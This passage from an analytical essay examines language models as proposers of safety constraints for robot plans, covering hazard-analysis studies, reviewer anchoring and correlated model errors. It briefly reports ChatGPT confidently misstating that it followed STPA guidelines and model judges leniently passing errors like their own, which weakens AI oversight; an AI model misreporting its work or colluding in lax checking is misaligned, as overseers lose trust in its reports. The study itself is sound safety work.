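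Showing reviewers two plans side by side might make them less likely to approve whatever is on the screen, because they have to choose one. Siu and colleagues similarly propose asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a single one is. They also propose showing example executions next to a specification, but they tested neither idea.

### Asking about unclear instructions

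The navigation filter in *From Words to Safety* uses GPT-4o to translate each safety instruction into a template with fields for the type of constraint, the object, the distance to keep and the speed limits. If an instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with another, the model has to ask the user for clarification before it fills in the template.

The researchers gave the model 12 instructions five times each. It filled in the template correctly in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked the user in the other eight. It is encouraging that the model never misread an instruction without asking, but the set of instructions is small, and the researchers did not study how well real users answer such questions.

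Some instructions were vague. One, "Fruits can fall from the trees", only stated a danger and left the model to work out what the robot should do. In simulated trials with this instruction and one about taking extra care near stairs, the robot always respected the constraint but reached its goal only 60% of the time.

The system asks questions only about the instructions it receives, so it will not ask about knocking if the author never mentions it. The agents in AM-Bench also seldom asked when the missing information was a constraint. A proposer that turns each suggestion into a question would avoid this problem, but only for the constraints it suggests.

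### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers have been testing language models in a similar arrangement since 2023, with the model listing dangers and experts judging the list. Much of this work uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a structured method for finding unsafe control actions. Analysts first write down the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, and draw a diagram of what controls what. They then go through every control action and ask whether a hazard could result if the controller

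- does not take the action;
- takes it;
- takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

For the task "open the door of room 12", the third question leads to the knocking rule, because opening the door before knocking is an action in the wrong order. But this works only if someone listed a loss of privacy or dignity at the start. Otherwise, opening the door too early leads to no hazard on the list, so the analysis doesn't produce the rule.

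In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions of this form about a water heater, such as whether switching the heating on too early could make the water dangerously hot. They graded each answer word by word themselves, and found something useful in 64% of the answers and something wrong in 59%. The share of wrong words rose from 11% for the simplest version of the heater to 36% for the most complex.

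The researchers also told ChatGPT that the dangerous events they had listed were the only ones. When they left that sentence out in early trials, ChatGPT suggested others, such as the water in the tank freezing. Including the sentence made the answers easier to score, but it also suppressed the kind of suggestion that a specification author with an incomplete list would want.

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers with published expert analyses of an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. When they asked for the whole analysis in a single request, ChatGPT found some new unsafe actions but missed some that the experts had found. When they went through the method step by step, it found all of the experts' unsafe actions and more. It did best when people examined each answer and used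 it to write the next question, although this took the most time and skill. That result is partly due to the people, and a second team might have found more than the original experts without any model.

Qi and colleagues also found that a prompt spelling out the parts of an unsafe control action produced a higher share of correct suggestions than a general-purpose prompt, but on average 1.5 fewer correct suggestions per control action. A prompt designed to save the reviewer time can therefore reduce recall.

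Later results vary widely. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), slides from an MIT workshop, calls ChatGPT's hazards for a satellite "still very wrong" because they were component failures instead of dangerous states of the whole satellite. ChatGPT had confidently claimed to be following the guidelines. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini produced on their own. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested models on HAZOP, a method engineers use for industrial plants. Only 19% to 37% of the scenarios the models generated were valid, and most of the safeguards they suggested were procedures for people to follow.

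The best figures come from Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's braking system, along with lists of losses and hazards, and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions. People familiar with STPA judged the results.

| | Useful | Correct but not useful | Wrong | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
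| Diemert and Weber, share of words | 35% | 38% | 27% | not measured |
| Qi and colleagues | reported per control action | not reported | not reported | some with one request, none when working step by step |
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues, share of 50 unsafe actions | 78% | 12% | 10% | not measured |

Raeisdanaei and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for 50 scenarios that could lead to a loss, and the judges rated 98% of them useful. This figure seems too high. The diagram showed an aircraft's brakes, but the list of hazards included some from unrelated systems, and 22 of the scenarios were about these. In one, a satellite fails to collect scientific data because of a communication error. The judges rated all 22 correct and useful. The braking example is also public, so it may have been in the model's training data.

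People who make reference lists also overlook things. In another test, GPT-4o matched hazards to the losses they could lead to, using examples from the official STPA handbook. It linked unnecessary radiation exposure of a non-patient to physical injury of "a patient or nonpatient", a link missing from the handbook. A study that scores a proposer against an expert's list would count such a link as spurious.

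The tool around a model can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard-analysis tool that uses a language model and identifies hazards such as the tool emailing a report before anyone has resolved its validation errors. A tool that suggests constraints would similarly need to ensure that the planner enforces the same clause that the reviewer approved.

### What a ready-made list does to a reviewer

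A list of suggestions may change what reviewers think of for themselves. Diemert and Weber felt that reading ChatGPT's reasons, even wrong ones, made them think critically and often led them to ideas that were not in its answer. However, they did not compare this with working alone.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a controlled experiment in which 29 developers reviewed programs, either from scratch or starting from a review presented as automatically generated. They kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT had raised. Those who started from a review mostly looked at the places in the code that it mentioned, while those who started from scratch commented on widely different places. Starting from ChatGPT's review did not increase the number of serious problems developers found compared with reviewing by hand.

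Checking a robot's specification is similar to code review, though not the same. If authors behave like these developers, a list with the child rule and the fridge rule would draw their attention to hot drinks and appliances and away from the door of room 12. In homes that use several reviewers, people who start from the same list would largely check the same items, whereas they would likely think of different things if each started from scratch. Having reviewers write down their own constraints before they see the model's would preserve some of that variety, but none of these studies tested this.

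Long lists are another problem. By Raeisdanaei and colleagues' count, a system with only 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. Models also write redundant rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents (2025)* compares a person's rule with a model's rule for a customer-service agent's user-lookup tool. Both were correct, but the model's was much longer because it included many checks that the rules for other tools already covered. The redundancy check could remove some of this repetition before review.

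Brunke and colleagues report 60% precision and 99% recall. At those rates, a person reviewing a scene with 50 real constraints would see about 83 suggestions, about 33 of them spurious. None of the studies here measured how many suggestions people can review before they become careless, so there is no good basis for deciding how many a model should make.

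## Whether the model's blind spots become the specification's

A model's *blind spots*, the kinds of constraint it regularly fails to suggest, do not always become the specification's, because the author has usually written some of the specification too. But a reviewer who works through the model's list, however carefully, sees only the constraints the model suggested.

Let N be the set of conditions that the author would insist on. Write W for those the author writes without help, and R for those the model suggests and the author accepts. The finished specification contains W and R together, so it lacks

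$$N \setminus (W \cup R) = (N \setminus W) \cap (N \setminus R)$$

A condition is missing from the specification only if the author and the model both omit it. Suppose the person writing the tea order used to work as a carer and adds the knocking rule without help, and the model suggests the child rule and the fridge rule. The specification then includes all three rules, even though the model missed the one about knocking.

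A model could still miss many of the same constraints as the specification's author, because models learn from what people write down, and people seldom write down what they take for granted. The studies of model errors below compare models with other models, so they provide little evidence about whether models and authors share blind spots.

### When the claim holds

If the model writes the whole specification, W is empty and the formula reduces to N \ R, so the specification lacks exactly what the model missed. An author who types "bring hot tea to room 12, and knock first" and lets a model write all the formulas may not notice that they now depend on the model to keep the knock, even though they thought of it themselves. Models can lose such details, as when AutoSafeLTL's repairs effectively deleted part of a driving instruction. A tool can prevent this by storing the author's clauses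 where the model can't edit them and joining the model's suggestions to them with ∧.

The claim also holds if the author stops looking. Take 20 unstated constraints, and suppose that an author who reread the specification would find 8 of them. A model finds 14, and 3 of the author's 8 are among the 6 it misses. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Who looks for missing constraints | Still missing |
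|---|---|
| The author, rereading | 12 |
| The model, while the author stops looking | 6 |
| Both | 3 |

In the middle row, the author stops looking after the model's suggestions, so the specification omits exactly what the model omitted. The author still does better than without the model, but misses 3 constraints that rereading would have added. With a poor proposer that found only 6 of the 20 constraints, an author who stopped looking would miss 14 and would have done better by rereading alone. Developers who started from a generated code review mostly looked where it pointed, which suggests that some authors will stop looking too.

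Finally, the claim holds if the author relies on a checker that misses whatever the proposer misses. A program can't fill the gap, since formal checks cover only what somebody has already written down. A second model could, but only if it is told to look for missing constraints. If it only accepts or rejects the listed suggestions, it can't add the knocking rule, even if it would have thought of it.

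### A second model, in numbers

Suppose again that a task has 20 unstated constraints. A proposer with a recall of 0.7 misses 6 of them. A second model with the same recall then makes its own list, and the author merges the two. If c is the probability that the second model misses a constraint that the first one missed, the merged list lacks

$$20 \times 0.3 \times c$$

constraints on average. If the models err independently, c is 0.3 and 1.8 constraints remain. If the second model also misses 80% of what the first missed, 4.8 remain, and the second model has barely helped. These figures are illustrative, as nobody has measured c for omitted constraints.

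Adding models helps only with constraints that some models miss and others suggest. Suppose that no model ever suggests 4 of the 20 constraints, and that each model independently misses each of the other 16 one time in eight. Each model then still has a recall of 0.7 on average.

| Models whose lists the author merges | Missing, independent errors | Missing, 4 shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
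| 2 | 1.8 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 4.03 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 4.00 |

Shared blind spots also make a list look more complete than it is. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. An author could estimate the total number of constraints the same way, by multiplying the lengths of two models' lists and dividing by the number of items on both. Suppose there are 20 constraints and each model lists 14. If the models' errors are independent, the lists share 9.8 items on average, and the estimate is 14 × 14 / 9.8 = 20. If the second model misses 80% of what the first missed, the lists share 12.8 items, and the estimate is 15.3. The merged list has 15.2 items, so the author would conclude that almost nothing is missing when 4.8 constraints are missing.

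### How alike model errors are

Measuring this takes some care because two accurate models agree often just by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that subtracts the agreement one would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

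A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

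Nine models also judged other models' free-text answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Judges generally gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A model that checks another model's list of proposed constraints may therefore be too lenient if the two make similar mistakes.

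In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Using models from different developers helped less than one might hope. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this agreement by only about 2 percentage points, and more accurate models agreed more, regardless of developer. On the second, sharing a developer added 6.6 points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Developer names are also an unreliable guide to whether models will make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim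 and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

For omissions, what matters is whether two models fail on the same item, because there is only one way to leave out a constraint. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models that judge which of two responses is better. Their main group consisted of five small open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt, which makes ten judges. The average correlation ρ between the errors of two judges was 0.21. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

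$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5$$

This number measures how much statistical information the votes carry and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three developers, had a correlation of 0.56. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across the six strong models in the study, errors were about as correlated between developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

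On a second set of questions, about safety, the same trio from three developers had a correlation of 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below the judges' average of 71%.

If two proposers have the same miss rate m, and their omissions have correlation ρ, the probability that the second misses what the first missed is

$$c = m + \rho(1 - m)$$

We can use this to see how such correlations would affect the 20 constraints above if we assume that omissions behave like errors of judgement, which has not been tested.

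| Source of the correlation | ρ | Missing of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 1.8 |
| Ten open-weight judges | 0.21 | 2.7 |
| Strong models from different developers | 0.42 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| The illustrative 80% overlap | 0.71 | 4.8 |

The 80% overlap is therefore pessimistic, but not wildly so.

Strong and weak models shared few errors, with a correlation of 0.07, which is more useful for suggesting constraints than for voting. On Hossain and colleagues' first set of questions, adding the weak models to all six strong ones raised the accuracy of a majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the trio alone. When an author merges lists, a constraint such as knocking is included if even one model suggests it. Adding a weak model with a recall of only 0.5 and a correlation of 0.07 would leave 3.3 constraints missing,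 fewer than adding a second strong model with a correlation of 0.42 or 0.56. However, merging also collects every model's spurious constraints.

Even a model with a different design can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied two models that return probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of text. They took the 84 most confident errors that one of these models, Jev, made on graded scales, and gave the same items to three language models from different companies. The language models gave Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the other model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

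Counting some of these as errors may be unfair to the models, because on the sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. But Rao and Callison-Burch consider one explanation that is relevant here. The raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria did not mention, which would lead every judge that had only the text to err in the same direction. They call this explanation exploratory, and it doesn't fit the Decider well.

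None of these studies measures omitted constraints. Their models choose among supplied answers, whereas a model that suggests constraints has to come up with the missing ones itself. A closer example comes from *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis in the car industry. An expert describes a car that accelerates unexpectedly on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model describes a straight road and gives no distance. Both omitted details can affect how well a driver could control the car. But one model's omission doesn't show whether a second model would also leave out the slope.

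The most direct sign that models share omissions comes from NormAct, where planners from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google never had the robot put the mop back unless someone reminded them. Any two of them would have had c = 1 for that norm. These models were only asked to plan, so a model asked to suggest missing constraints might do better.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers had a similar hope long before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the system runs them all and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, they will rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

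Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Twenty-seven versions passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases and then ran on a million more. Individually, they were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases.

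If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 cases, but this happened on 1,255. On two cases, eight of the 27 versions failed at once. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved versions from both universities, so recruiting from a second university did not remove the overlap.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and one of these was an omission. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same places. They do not blame the specification, which they had carefully corrected after an earlier experiment.

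Knight and Leveson's result came from one small program, and they say explicitly that it does not mean N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method still objected strongly enough that the two published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance test. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. Many of the faulty programs used the circle that passes through three points where the task called for the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes a different circle.

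Changing the agent made only a modest difference. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least one case, the two programs failed exactly the same cases in 65% of same-agent pairs and 55% of different-agent pairs.

Combining programs still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. The vote removed mistakes that only one program made but not the shared one, much as the merged lists above level off at 4 missing constraints.

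The parallel is limited because the tea task's requirements are themselves incomplete. These programmers and agents all had the same written requirements, and comparing their programs with a reference program could reveal their errors. In the tea task, five independent programs could all correctly implement `F delivered` and still result in walking in on the resident.

### A correct suggestion that leads to a worse plan

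Adding the child rule sent the robot on a detour through room 9, where a resident was asleep. If the author and the model share a blind spot, a correct suggestion can also cause a detour that does more harm than the original route. In another wing of the care home, for example, the robot has three ways to bring hot tea to a resident. The planner chooses the lowest-cost plan that the specification allows. The harm scores in this example are invented.

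| Plan | Cost | Unstated constraint it breaks | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut through a room where a resident is asleep | 5 | stay out of rooms where someone is asleep | 1 |
| Take the corridor where a child is playing | 6 | the child rule | 10 |
| Go through the dining room | 7 | none | 0 |

With only `F delivered`, the robot takes the first route and may wake someone. A proposer correctly suggests that the robot stay out of rooms where someone is asleep, and the author accepts. If the proposer doesn't suggest the child rule and the author doesn't think of it, the planner switches to the plan with a cost of 6, and the robot carries the hot cup past the child.

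Like any added clause, the suggested one permits no new plans. The specification allowed two bad plans before and now allows one. But the planner runs only the plan it ranks best, and the best-ranked plan that remains can be more harmful than the one the clause removed.

Suppose that the proposer raises each of the two constraints with probability r, independently, and that the more harmful plan has a harm of H where the cheapest has 1. The expected harm is then

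$$(1 - r)(1 + Hr)$$

With H = 10 and r = 0.7, the expected harm is 2.4, compared with 1 without suggestions. The proposer reduces the expected harm only if r is greater than (H − 1)/H, which is 0.9 here.

The result depends on which plan has the lowest cost. If the corridor with the child cost 5 and the sleeping resident's room cost 6, the same proposer would cut the expected harm from 10 to 3.2. It is unknown how often real tasks have the unfavourable arrangement, but an author can check for it by comparing the plans before and after adding each clause. If the robot's route changes, the new route needs as much scrutiny as the old one.

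### Bringing in outside information

A remedy for blind spots that the author and the model share has to supply something that neither has. One way to judge a remedy is to check whether it would give different answers for the two care homes, which have the same specification even though only the first home's residents insist on a knock.

| Remedy | Tells the two homes apart? | Likely to leave out |
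|---|---|---|
| A second model from another developer | no | omissions that both models share |
| A model trained on different data | only if the data come from the homes | whatever the data leave out |
| Incident records | if somebody recorded complaints | harms that nobody reports |
| Residents and staff | yes | what they are too used to mention |
| Physical simulation | no | anything that matters for reasons other than physics |

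A second model is worth using because it is cheap to run and catches misses that happen by chance, even though it adds no information about the home. The correlations above are a reason to prefer a second model that is quite unlike the first over another strong one. However, it is hard to verify that two models were trained on different data, because developers seldom disclose their training data. The Decider, one of the few models in these studies with published details, has training code that uses an OpenAI model to label some of its examples. Training the second model on a care home's own notes would add information about the home, but letting the first model read the notes might provide most of the same benefit.

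Incident records, like the hospital reports Sermanet and colleagues used, describe real events, but mostly injuries. The knocking rule is more likely to appear in a complaints file, if the home keeps one. A new robot has no records of its own, and records of human carers won't include mistakes that only a robot would make.

Only the residents can settle a question like whether to knock at room 12. Consulting experts instead doesn't remove blind spots. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) says that many established methods of hazard analysis rely heavily on expert brainstorming or concentrate on component failures, which makes them less suited to finding hazards that arise from how people use a system. Residents have blind spots too. Someone whose carers have always knocked may never think to ask for it. Showing residents a concrete plan would probably prompt them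 better than asking an open question, and the mutants that survive a specification supply such plans.

A physical simulator adds facts that neither a formula nor a model's general knowledge contains, such as whether a full cup spills when the robot turns a corner at a given speed. It could also show that the detour past the child brings the cup within the child's reach. But it reports a spill as a problem only if someone has specified that spills are a problem, and it cannot detect that entering unannounced is rude. A person watching the simulation might notice the rudeness.

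Whichever sources an author uses, the tool that combines their lists can introduce errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* also lists the hazard that such a tool might compare findings from different models by their wording alone, and so drop or double-count findings that mean the same thing. It would then report a false level of agreement and send reviewers to the wrong places. For constraints that already exist as formulas, the equivalence check that SELP uses to group translations avoids this. But a person has to recognise a resident's remark that "the night staff just barge in" as the knocking rule.
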